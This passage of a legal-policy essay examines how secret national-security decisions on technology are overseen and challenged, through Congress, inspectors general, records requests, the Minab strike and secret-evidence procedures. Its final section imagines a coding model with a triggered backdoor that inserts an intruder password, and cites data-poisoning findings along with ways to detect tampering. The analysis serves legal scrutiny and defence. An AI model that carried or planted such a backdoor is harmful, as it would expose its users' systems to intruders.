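**Shareholders.** Investors could sue if the company misled them, for example by advertising that its models never choose targets on their own. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that investors can sue over an omission under the main antifraud rule only if it makes an actual statement misleading. The advertisement could become misleading when the company delivers the model, and correcting it might hint at the order. Securities law excuses companies from certain bookkeeping duties when an agency head gives them a written directive on a national security matter, but that exemption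 does not clearly cover false statements to investors.

Shareholders would also need to learn that the order existed, but the managers who know about it cannot tell them. A cautious lawyer would probably advise the company to delete the sentence from its website before delivery, along with a few others to hide which one mattered.

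## Congress, inspectors, whistleblowers and public records

The Seattle company's managers cannot tell shareholders or users about the secret order, but other people might bring it to light. A congressional committee could ask for it, an inspector general could investigate it, or a cleared engineer could report it. Unlike a plaintiff, none of them would have to show a personal injury, and some could read the classified annex. They matter most in areas where courts have little power, such as export licensing.

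### What Congress can see, say and change

Members of Congress can read classified information without a security clearance, but their staff need one, and the executive branch controls what it hands over. By law, agencies must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The president can limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight congressional leaders. Other statutes require notice of particular decisions. The letters about Anthropic were notices of this kind, but they left out the required discussion of less intrusive measures.

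Officials often put the important part of a report to Congress in a classified annex. Committees also write annexes to their own intelligence and defense bills, with budgets and instructions for secret programs. A committee could use an annex to tell the Defense Department to stop paying for a particular AI model, without the developer or voters knowing. Members who read it could not ask an outside engineer whether its technical claims were right, and cleared lawyers face the same restriction in court.

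The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in congressional proceedings. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this protection in 1971 when he read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee hearing. But either chamber can discipline a member who reveals secrets, so most members only hint. Senator Ron Wyden warned in 2011 that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" to learn how the government secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. He knew that the government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, but he could not say so. The public learned of the program from Edward Snowden's leak in 2013, and Congress ended it two years later.

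Congress normally has to pass a law to overturn a decision, and that takes the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber. It can also withhold funding, hold up nominations or subpoena records. The majority party usually controls subpoenas, so a committee led by the president's party may never issue one.

Congress has sometimes uncovered closely guarded secrets. The Senate intelligence committee's staff spent years reading CIA documents about its secret prisons. In December 2014 the committee published a summary of about 500 pages, which contradicted much of what the CIA had told the White House, Congress and the public about its interrogations. The next year Congress limited all government interrogators to the methods in an Army manual. The investigation came too late to help the prisoners, because President Obama had already ended the program in 2009. The full report is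 still secret.

### Congress and export licenses

The export act keeps licensing records from the public, but the chair or senior minority member of a relevant committee can request them. The committee may not reveal what a company submitted in confidence unless the full committee decides that withholding it is against the national interest.

A committee cannot request records of a sale it does not know about. U.S. Congress' *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025), signed in August 2025, partly addresses this problem. It requires the Commerce Department to send one House and one Senate committee a yearly report on certain export license applications. For each application, the report must list the applicant, end user, item, estimated value, date and decision. It must also include the results of end-use checks, in which officials verify where exported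 goods went. Congress could already request all of this information, as Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* points out, but the department must now send it without being asked.

The law leaves large gaps. It covers only buyers that are in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, and are also on the Entity List or a similar BIS list of military end users. It does not cover a sale of Nvidia chips to an unlisted Chinese company or the Texas cloud company's plan to serve a retailer in Singapore. BIS does not have to report its reasons or the conditions of a license, so a committee could learn that BIS had approved a sale without learning that the seller had promised the government a share of the revenue. BIS must also leave out anything that might jeopardize an ongoing investigation. Only the aggregate statistics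 are exempt from the law's confidentiality rule.

Exporters reasonably worry about even this much disclosure. A lawyer told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that a company could perhaps sue over a leaked report, but that its reputation would already have suffered. The first report was due in August 2026.

### Inspectors general and congressional auditors

Most large agencies have an inspector general, who investigates waste and misconduct inside the agency and reports to both its head and Congress. Inspectors general can read classified files, including the kind of intelligence report that might prompt a license denial, and they often publish unclassified versions of their findings. They can recommend that an agency change a decision but cannot force it to. The Secretary of Defense can stop the department's inspector general from investigating certain intelligence matters and operational plans,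 but Congress must then be notified.

Inspectors general have produced rare figures on how accurate secret evidence is. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, examined the FBI's four applications to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. He found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications, all of which judges had approved after hearing only from the government. Horowitz then sampled 29 other applications. By 2021 the government had reported 209 errors in them to the court, four of which the Justice Department considered material.

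Most of those errors were therefore minor, and we can infer little from the sample about the intelligence behind an export license or a sanction. But the judges had missed the errors, which were discovered because someone with full access and no stake in the wiretaps compared the applications with the FBI's files. The FBI changed its procedures afterwards.

The president can weaken oversight by inspectors general by firing them. In January 2025 President Trump removed about 17, including the Defense Department's. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law by not giving Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons. She did not reinstate them, because he could give the notice and fire them again. The remaining staff kept working, and in December 2025 the Defense Department's acting inspector general reported that Secretary Pete Hegseth had violated department rules by sending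 details of a coming strike in Yemen over Signal, a commercial messaging app. Hegseth had declined an interview, and he kept his job.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, so the president cannot fire its head. It has auditors with security clearances who can turn secret findings into public ones. In 2018 it reported that military testers had found serious cybersecurity flaws in nearly all the weapons systems they examined during development, without naming the systems. But GAO cannot sue to obtain foreign intelligence records, and agencies can ignore its conclusions. GAO took a year to find that BIS's press release on the AI Diffusion Rule was legally a rule, and the finding did not make BIS enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

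### Officials and engineers who report wrongdoing

An intelligence employee can report an "urgent concern", such as a serious violation of law, to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If the inspector general finds it credible, the agency head has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. In 2019 an official used this procedure to report that President Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint credible, but the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it on the Justice Department's advice. The inspector general told the committees that a complaint existed, and they received the text within weeks. The House impeached Trump that December, and he fired the inspector general the following April.

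That complaint succeeded because the inspector general defied pressure. The law itself gives the employee limited protection. The main federal whistleblower statute does not cover staff of the intelligence agencies, and other executive branch officials mostly enforce the separate rules against retaliation. An agency can also end someone's career by revoking a clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of such a decision. An employee who gives classified documents to a reporter can go to prison, whatever the documents show. In 2021 a judge sentenced Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, to 45 months for leaking records about drone strikes.

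Staff at AI companies have different protections. Federal law bars defense contractors from punishing employees who report lawbreaking or gross mismanagement on a contract to Congress, an inspector general or the GAO. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

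Neither law lets anyone give classified information to someone not cleared to receive it. Suppose a cleared safety engineer in San Francisco discovers that a model her company is secretly retraining for the military gives dangerously wrong answers. She can tell the Defense Department's inspector general, but she cannot give the details to the California attorney general, because a state law cannot authorize her to reveal federal secrets. An uncleared colleague who noticed the odd training job might be free to describe it, but he would probably not know why it mattered.

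### Asking for the records

Two exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act cover most of the records about national security decisions on technology. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, and Exemption 3 covers information that another statute makes confidential, including export licensing records and CFIUS filings. Under Exemption 3, an agency only has to show that the statute covers the record, not that disclosure would cause harm, so a routine license application can be as hard to get as an intelligence report. BIS failed to show that the statute covered the file on YMTC.

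Officials can also refuse to say whether they have any records. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. The refusal makes sense because if the National Security Agency denied having records about a phone tap whenever there was no tap, anyone who did not get a denial could conclude that their phone was tapped.

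On July 18, 2025, the D.C. Circuit made it easier for agencies to defend refusals to confirm or deny that they have requested records. The Project for Privacy and Surveillance Accountability, an advocacy group, had asked for records on whether intelligence agencies had collected the communications of 48 current and former members of the congressional intelligence committees, which oversee those agencies, or revealed the members' names in intelligence reports. The agencies would not say whether they had such records.

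The group argued that the agencies had broken the executive order on classification because they had not set a date for declassifying the information or marked it with the required details, such as who had classified it and why. According to Notice & Comment's *FOIA and Classification Procedures*, the group lost because the court held that officials take these steps after deciding to classify something, so skipping them does not undo the decision. Some information, such as whether records exist, also has no document to mark. The court added that an agency can refuse to confirm or deny that records exist without first searching for them.

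Notice & Comment accepts that a missing label should not expose a real secret. But a declassification date and a written reason help judges decide, years later, whether information still needs protection. If agencies can omit the date and reason without losing in court, they have less reason to supply them, and old information may stay secret longer than it should.

One agency's public statement may not force another to answer a records request. After the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, the Committee to Protect Journalists asked four intelligence agencies, including the CIA and the FBI, for records on their duty to warn him of threats. It argued that the State Department had already confirmed that there were none. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *DC Circuit issues two notable FOIA decisions*, the D.C. Circuit did not treat that statement as an admission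 by the intelligence agencies. By the same logic, if a researcher asked the National Security Agency whether it held a copy of a company's model weights, a Commerce Department official's remark about them might not force an answer.

Public records requests sometimes succeed. In 2014 a federal appeals court in New York ordered the government to release much of a secret legal memo justifying the drone killing of an American citizen, because officials had already defended the killing in public. The journalist Azmat Khan used requests and lawsuits to obtain more than 1,300 military assessments of reported civilian casualties, which the *New York Times* published in 2021. The assessments showed repeated failures caused by flawed intelligence. The next year the Defense Department adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm. A court would have struggled to order such a plan, but a later Secretary of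 Defense could still drop it.

### Redactions under state AI laws

State AI laws require companies to publish some information that a public records request might not reach. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, along with summaries of their risk assessments for new models. Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows California's approach closely and allows redactions on similar grounds.

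The developer decides which information threatens national security, and that information does not have to be classified. This is practical, because a company that finds a way to make a pathogen more dangerous should not have to publish it while waiting for a federal ruling. It also lets a company cite national security to hide an embarrassing test result. The state attorney general can investigate and ask for the full text. But if the withheld passage contains a score from one of the federal government's classified benchmarks, state investigators would need security clearances and a federal decision that they have a need to know the score.

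### Deeks's two black boxes

Ashley Deeks argues in *The Double Black Box* that AI will make all of this oversight harder. The first box is the secrecy around national security work, and the second is the AI model inside it, whose results even its users often cannot explain. An overseer with full access to classified files could still fail to learn why a system made a recommendation.

*Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) describes how AI could make national security decisions harder to oversee, both inside and outside the executive branch. Government lawyers would struggle to trace the data behind a model, especially if a contractor had trained it, so they could not easily judge whether an operation was lawful. Members of Congress might not know how much a weapon had done on its own, why it had failed, or whether AI had helped produce an important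 intelligence report, so they might not know which incidents to investigate. Deeks also suspects that many members would rather not investigate, because both parties see AI as essential to competing with China.

Patel adds that Congress's usual notification rules fit AI badly because they were designed for distinct events, such as a covert operation, while a system that supports battlefield decisions may run all day. But she is less pessimistic about the secrecy surrounding national security programs. Congress required the executive branch to review important surveillance court opinions for release, and the public learned how some programs worked and whether agencies had followed the rules. Deeks's own book describes two cases in which public objections made agencies change their plans for AI.

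### What came out about the Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, next to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the dead at 156, including 120 children. Iranian officials say more than 175 people died. The military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, AI-enabled software for combining intelligence and directing operations, to help choose targets.

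Reporters learned the outline within two weeks. On March 5 Reuters revealed that an initial military inquiry pointed to American forces. The Washington Post (2026) then reported that the mistake was probably an intelligence error, after speaking to more than a dozen people who would not give their names. More details followed over the next six months:

- Officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings appeared in the military's own targeting software, sources told CNN, as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts.
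- American personnel knew within hours that they had hit a school, and both staff cuts and reliance on Palantir's system contributed to the failure. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) attributes these findings to an unreleased Defense Department review.
- Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to a Bloomberg report cited in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

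The official record contains much less detail. Egypt Independent reported that investigators sent their findings in April to Central Command, which ran the war. An official said the later delay occurred because the failures went back years and needed more study. In May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the investigation was "complex" because the school was on an active missile base. On June 24 President Trump said, "I don't think it was us."

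In July more than two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified account within a week and a briefing for Congress. They had no power to subpoena it, and the department replied that the investigation was ongoing (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October Bloomberg reported that the findings had been nearly finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold them until after the November 3 elections at the earliest (Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). On November 26 the findings were still unpublished, and the public had no official account of who approved the target, what Maven had shown them, or how carefully anyone had checked it.

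Minab supports the first half of Deeks's argument better than the second. The causes reported so far are old intelligence, ignored warnings and too few staff, all of which a senator could understand without knowing about machine learning. Ordinary secrecy was enough to keep them out of the official record. The software even seems to have displayed the warning that people needed. Maven's role is less clear, and Deeks may prove right about it. If the system recommended the school, investigators have to establish whether it did so only because its data was old or for some reason nobody can reconstruct. The department has not published its review, so outsiders cannot tell whether the investigators answered that question.

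The press did far more than Congress to inform the public, but it depended on officials who risked their jobs or prosecution. Leaks also give readers no way to check what a source left out. For example, the reports agree that AI helped with targeting, but readers cannot tell from them how much difference it made.

The department has also reduced what future overseers will be able to find. It ended the civilian harm program in 2025, months before the war, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the department also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. Subpoenas and records requests cannot recover information that nobody collected. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian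 harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the result afterwards, rather than in whether a person or a machine decides.

Democratic committee chairs may be able to subpoena the review after the new Congress begins in January 2027. They have a good precedent for demanding a public version. In October 2015, an American aircraft attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Less than seven months later, Central Command published about 3,000 pages of its investigation, with secret passages blacked out.

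## Ways to test secret evidence more fairly

The Kunduz report explained a mistake that nobody could undo, but a court can catch one while the decision can still change, if someone with reason to doubt the evidence gets to respond to it. DJI's lawsuit over the Chinese military company list shows how much a response can matter. The Defense Department hid one of its findings entirely but let DJI read at least part of four others. In 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected three of those four.

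One finding relied on DJI's supposed presence in a military-linked development zone in Xi'an. The department had confused two zones there, and the DJI building it cited was in Shenzhen, more than 1,000 miles away. Another finding said that the Chinese state owned DJI, but the department had no evidence of how large a stake any state fund held. The third tied DJI to a Chinese ministry through one employee's past project and a safety standard for civilian drones. Agencies sometimes classify their strongest evidence, so the hidden finding may be better supported, but nobody on DJI's side can tell whether it is.

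Courts and legislatures have tried or proposed several ways to let someone answer secret evidence without publishing it:

| Procedure | Who sees the evidence | Who may argue about it | What the affected party learns | If the government refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US criminal trials | The judge, and often cleared defense lawyers | Defense lawyers, except when the judge reviews proposed cuts alone | A redacted text, a summary or an admission | The judge dismisses the charges or imposes a lesser penalty |
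| Cleared counsel in US civil suits | The judge and the party's own lawyer | The party's own lawyer | Nothing secret | Unsettled |
| US surveillance court | The judges and sometimes an outside lawyer | The outside lawyer, mainly on legal questions | Usually nothing, not even that the case exists | The court can reject the surveillance request |
| British closed hearings | The judge and a special advocate | The special advocate | A summary, sometimes a very thin one | The judge can exclude the evidence or make the government concede a point |
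| EU sanctions cases | The judges, if officials produce it | Both sides, on whatever officials disclose | The reasons, plus evidence or a summary where possible | The judges disregard any reason that officials cannot support |
| State Secrets Protection Act bills (never passed) | The judge, and cleared lawyers if the judge allows | The same lawyers | An unclassified substitute where possible | The judge decides the point against the government if it is the defendant |

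### Summaries and admissions in criminal trials

Congress passed the *Classified Information Procedures Act* (1980) largely because of "graymail", in which a defendant threatens to reveal secrets in court unless prosecutors drop the case. The act requires defendants to give notice of any classified information they expect to use. A judge then decides what the defendant may use, and closes the hearing if the Attorney General asks.

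Prosecutors can offer to replace classified information with an unclassified summary or with a statement admitting the facts it would tend to prove. If a defendant needs a cable showing that a supervisor approved a shipment, prosecutors might admit that the supervisor approved it, so the jury learns of the approval while the cable's source stays hidden. The judge must accept the replacement if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense".

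If the replacement fails that test and the Attorney General still objects to disclosure, the judge normally has to dismiss the charges. The judge can instead drop some counts, strike a witness's testimony, or decide the disputed point against the government. For example, a judge dismissed the charges against Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief involved in the Iran-Contra affair, after the Attorney General blocked disclosure, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal. In 2011 prosecutors withdrew evidence against Thomas Drake, a former National Security Agency official, rather than reveal details of the agency's technology, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor.

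The act still excludes the defense at one important stage. Before trial, prosecutors can ask to cut or summarize classified documents that the defense would otherwise receive. The Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Classified Information and the Rights of Criminal Defendants* (2016) explains that the judge decides whether the shortened version is good enough without hearing from the defense. Having a security clearance does not entitle a defense lawyer to take part. In Donald Trump's prosecution over the 2020 election, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2023) refused to show his cleared lawyers even the parts of such a request that prosecutors had not marked as classified.

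Civil courts have been reluctant to borrow these procedures. Richard Horn, a former drug enforcement agent, sued over an alleged illegal wiretap of his phone in Burma in 1993. He asked Judge Royce Lamberth to adapt the 1980 act to his case. Aftergood (2006), in *SEALED v. SEALED*, reports that Lamberth refused in 2004, reasoning that the state secrets privilege is "absolute" and that adapting the act would make it less than absolute.

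The Supreme Court in *Reynolds* treated civil suits against the government differently from criminal prosecutions because someone else starts the civil suits. But a company challenging a listing is in much the same position as a criminal defendant. Officials started the dispute by listing the company, and they can end it by withdrawing the listing. If the Defense Department refused to summarize its hidden finding about DJI, it could keep the finding secret, but a judge could disregard it and decide whether the other findings were enough to support the listing.

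### A company's own lawyer, with a clearance

In March 2025, DJI proposed a simpler solution, asking the court to order the Pentagon to show the classified record to a DJI lawyer who already held a Top Secret clearance, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DJI Says Pentagon Should Be Ordered to Produce Confidential Info* (2025). DJI argued that the hidden passages were relevant, that meaningful review required its lawyer's help, and that no alternative would do.

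Those arguments closely follow *Al Odah v. United States* (2009), in which the D.C. Circuit explained when cleared lawyers for Guantanamo prisoners could see classified evidence. The prisoners had a stronger claim than DJI does because the Constitution entitles them to have a judge review their imprisonment, while DJI is contesting a label under a statute that lets officials show the evidence to the judge alone. *Judge May Review Classified DOD Evidence In DJI Drone Case* (Foretek, 2025) reported that Judge Friedman said he might need to read the classified reasoning himself. He then ruled without it, and the appeals court left the question of access for him to consider.

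It is also unclear whether a judge can order access when the government objects. Horn's case returned to Lamberth after an appeal, and by 2009 he had learned that the government had misled him about whether a CIA officer in the case was still under cover. That August he ruled that the lawyers on both sides had a "need to know" secrets their clients already possessed. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2009) reported that the Justice Department said he was "without authority" to decide this, and that the government appealed in September. The parties settled for $3 million before the appeals court ruled, and Lamberth vacated his order. An order giving DJI's lawyer access would go further than Lamberth's, because the lawyer would learn secrets that DJI has never known.

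Cleared lawyers also have trouble using what they read. In the prosecution over the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in Africa, a defendant's lawyers could see classified material but could not share it with him. An appeals court accepted this partly because the lawyers could discuss with him the relevant facts that the government had declassified or agreed to admit. Without such admissions, DJI's lawyer might be unable to check an accusation with the company.

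The lawyer also depends on her opponent, the government, for her security clearance. If she needs a clearance for most of her work, she has reason to worry about offending the people who grant it. In 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Mark Zaid, who had represented whistleblowers and federal employees for three decades. Zaid's suit, described in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, claims that the revocation violated the First Amendment and due process. A judge blocked the revocation that December while the case continued.

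### Outside advocates

An outside advocate can also give the judge a second view. Since 2015, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has had to keep a panel of at least five outsiders, most of them lawyers with security clearances. The court must normally appoint one of them when a case raises a new or significant legal question. These advocates argue for privacy and civil liberties, or explain technology, but they do not represent the surveillance target, who does not know about the case.

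In 2018 outside advocates argued that the FBI was searching Section 702 data for Americans' messages without keeping adequate records. Judge Boasberg, then on the surveillance court, agreed and adopted their proposal that agents write down a reason before reading the results of such a search. The special appeals court upheld part of his ruling in 2019, and the FBI changed its procedures.

That dispute was about rules, which an outsider can argue about without knowing the target. An outsider would find it much harder to discover that an informant lied about one person. The court also seldom appoints advocates when it considers individual wiretap applications like those on Carter Page, in which judges missed serious errors.

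British special advocates deal more directly with facts. They are security-cleared barristers who argue for the interests of a person excluded from closed hearings. Parliament created the role in 1997 for immigration cases involving national security, and the Justice and Security Act 2013 extended closed hearings to ordinary civil suits. The advocate and the excluded person can talk freely until the advocate reads the secret evidence. After that, the advocate needs the court's permission to ask the person anything about the case, and the government can object to the question.

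The British courts also decide how much the government must tell the excluded person. In *AF (No 3)* (2009), Britain's highest court held that terrorism suspects under strict restrictions on their movements must know enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions. The government then dropped the restrictions on some suspects rather than disclose more. But in *Tariq v Home Office* (2011), the Supreme Court did not require the same disclosure in an employment discrimination claim, and a company contesting a commercial restriction might not be entitled to it either.

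Ministers' annual reports record roughly 50 applications to use closed hearings under the 2013 act in its first five years. In 2011, 57 of the 69 special advocates had opposed expanding the use of these hearings, signing a response that called them "inherently unfair". They complained that they could not question the person they were helping, that the government disclosed material late, and that they had no practical way to get independent evidence or expert advice. A 2022 official review by the retired judge Duncan Ouseley supported some of their practical complaints, including that they needed more support staff.

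Special advocates have found mistakes that a judge might have missed. In 2006, an advocate working on two immigration cases noticed that the government had given inconsistent secret accounts of who had used a particular false passport. Neither man could have spotted this, because they were not allowed to see the secret evidence, and the judges would probably not have compared the two files. But if the cases had gone to different advocates, the error might have gone unnoticed.

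### The European rule

EU judges start by asking what officials can prove. The leading case involved Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU froze in 2001 because the United Nations had linked him to al-Qaeda. The EU's highest court ruled for him in 2008 because officials had not disclosed the evidence against him. Officials then sent him a short summary of reasons but kept his assets frozen, and he sued again.

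The court set out its rule in *Commission v Kadi* (2013). At least one of the reasons officials give must be specific and have a solid factual basis. If the person disputes a reason, officials must support it, and the person does not have to disprove it. If officials withhold evidence from the judges, the judges decide without it. If the judges can see the evidence but the person cannot, they consider whether a summary would help and how much the person's inability to respond weakens the evidence. Kadi won because officials had not substantiated any of the reasons against him.

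The court applied the rule to a technology supplier four months later. The EU had sanctioned Fulmen, an Iranian maker of electrical equipment, for allegedly working at a secret nuclear site. Officials said their sources were confidential. They produced no evidence, even for the judges, so Fulmen won.

American judges also require evidence, but they do not generally give less weight to evidence that the affected party could not answer. In *Nabizada*, the judge read the secret record and asked whether it contained substantial evidence. A European judge would also have to consider what Nabizada might have said in reply.

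One drawback of the European rule is that a company that did supply a weapons program can escape sanctions if the only proof would expose a spy. The rule also encourages officials to rely on news articles, which may be less accurate than the secret intelligence. Since 2015 the EU's lower court has had rules for receiving evidence that the other side cannot see, but governments appear to have made little use of them. The EU can also sanction a successful challenger again for new reasons, much as the Defense Department relisted Hesai.

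### Two kinds of reform in the United States

Murphy lists seven State Secrets Protection Act bills that members of Congress introduced between 2008 and 2016. The main versions would have required judges to read the disputed evidence itself instead of relying on an official's description. Under that rule, the judge in *Reynolds* would have read the accident report before deciding whether the widows could use it. Judges could also have let lawyers with security clearances take part and ordered the government to provide an unclassified substitute for the evidence. If the government was the defendant and refused to provide one, the judge would have decided the disputed point against it.

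Committees in both chambers approved versions, but neither chamber passed one. Attorney General Michael Mukasey objected in 2008 that the Senate bill would give judges a decision that belongs to the executive. The bills would have helped a litigant like the AI developer that needs classified logs to prove a breach of contract, but they would have done little for an exporter whose suit the export control law bars from the start.

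That exporter needs the second kind of reform. In *Challenging National Security List Designations in U.S. Courts*, Shi (2026) argues that the basic safeguards for government lists should be review under the Administrative Procedure Act and meaningful duties to give reasons. Ending the Entity List's exemption from this review would let a judge ask whether the "specific and articulable facts" that BIS needs actually exist. BIS could keep a company on the list during the case, which would address the worry about irreversible exports.

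But DJI could already sue under the APA and still received only a heading. A company on the Entity List would need both a right to have a judge test the facts and a summary specific enough to answer.

### Leaks, delay and control over clearances

The government's first objection is that every additional reader makes a leak more likely. The A-12 aircraft litigation supports this, although the first leak came from a former Navy official rather than a lawyer. In 2009 guards at Guantanamo found photographs of CIA personnel in prisoners' cells. Investigators concluded that the defense team had broken no law, and traced the disclosure of a covert officer's name to John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, who went to prison. These cases suggest that the larger danger may come from the many insiders who already know the secrets, though they do not show that lawyers never leak.

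Fairer procedures can also take longer. Under the 1980 act, if an appeal arises during a trial, the appeals court must hear it within four days and decide within four more. Disputes before trial can take far longer. Zacarias Moussaoui, whom prosecutors charged over the September 11 attacks, spent much of the time before his 2005 guilty plea litigating access to captured witnesses. Delay is a weaker objection in a listing case, because the listing normally stays in force during the case and the delay mostly hurts the company. Refusing access has not made DJI's case quick. Seventeen months after DJI asked to let its lawyer see the evidence, the appeals court sent the question back to Friedman.

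The most serious objection is constitutional. The government argues that the president controls classified information and that judges cannot decide who sees it. The Supreme Court gave this view considerable support in *Egan*, although that case concerned an employee's clearance, not evidence in a lawsuit. In his 2009 order, Lamberth directly challenged the executive's control.

The 1980 act mostly avoids the problem by letting officials refuse to disclose a secret and having the judge decide how the refusal affects their case. Congress could apply the same principle to listings and license denials without letting judges grant clearances. Officials might still object that they shouldn't have to lose a listing to keep a secret, but that objection is more about policy than about who controls the secret.

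### A model with an alleged backdoor

Suppose the Defense Department excludes an Atlanta developer's model, which writes software, as a supply-chain risk. A classified assessment says the model has a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when someone uses a particular trigger. The assessment makes three claims:

- When a prompt contains a certain phrase, the model writes code with a secret password that would let an intruder in.
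- An informant says that a foreign intelligence service paid one of the developer's engineers to plant this behavior.
- An intercepted message suggests that the model has other triggers.

The analysts have made a mistake. They tested a copy of the model from a reseller, and somebody had altered that copy after it left the developer.

The department first offers a one-sentence summary: "Testing found that the model can produce insecure code under certain conditions, and other information indicates that this was deliberate." The developer can do almost nothing with this, because every model sometimes writes insecure code, and the developer could try a million prompts without finding the trigger phrase. Cryptographers proved in 2022 that a backdoor can be planted so that no practical number of queries will reveal it, so a clean result would not prove that the model has no backdoor.

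Under the test from criminal trials, a judge should reject that summary and ask for a better one. The most useful addition would be the digital fingerprint of the file the analysts tested, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The developer could compare it with the fingerprint of its own model and find the mistake within minutes, without learning the trigger.

Whether the department can safely reveal the fingerprint depends on where it got the copy. If an analyst bought the copy openly from the reseller, disclosure would probably do little harm. If a spy took the copy from a foreign agency's computer, that agency could use the fingerprint to work out which machine was compromised. The judge would then have to decide whether a vaguer summary, such as "a copy obtained from a third party", was enough. It might be, because it would at least give the developer a reason to ask the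 judge to compare the files.

Suppose the judge lets the developer's lawyer and an independent engineer accepted by both sides read the assessment, and both have security clearances. The engineer gets the trigger phrase, the copy that the analysts tested, and the developer's official version. She compares the files' fingerprints and finds that they differ. She then runs thousands of coding tasks on each version, with and without the phrase. The analysts' copy inserts the password in 96% of answers containing the phrase and almost never otherwise. The official version never inserts it. She also tests similar phrases and other companies' models to check whether the phrase simply confuses models in general.

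The engineer's results would disprove the first claim against the official version. They would not rule out other triggers, so the intercepted message would still matter. She could search the official version for signs of hidden behavior, but she could not guarantee that she would find all of it.

If the official version also reacted to the phrase, the engineer could establish that the backdoor was real, but not who had planted it. Researchers at Anthropic and two British institutes found in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to create a simple backdoor, so a stranger could have put such documents on the internet for the developer to collect. The engineer would want to search the training data for the phrase. To keep the developer's staff from learning it, she could run the search herself or hide the phrase in a list of thousands of decoys. If she found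 a stranger's documents, the developer could argue that retraining without them was a less intrusive measure than exclusion.

The developer's lawyer could check only a small part of the claim about the bribed engineer. If the informant said that the engineer changed the training data in March, she could request access records for the whole team, so that nobody would learn which person she was asking about. The records might show that the engineer was on leave that month. If they showed that he had been working on the data, she would have no obvious next step, because she could not question him about the accusation and the department would probably refuse to let her question the informant.

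The judge would then have to decide how far to trust the department's statement that the informant had been right before. A judge following the European rule would give that statement less weight because the employee could not answer it, while an American judge would probably defer to the department.
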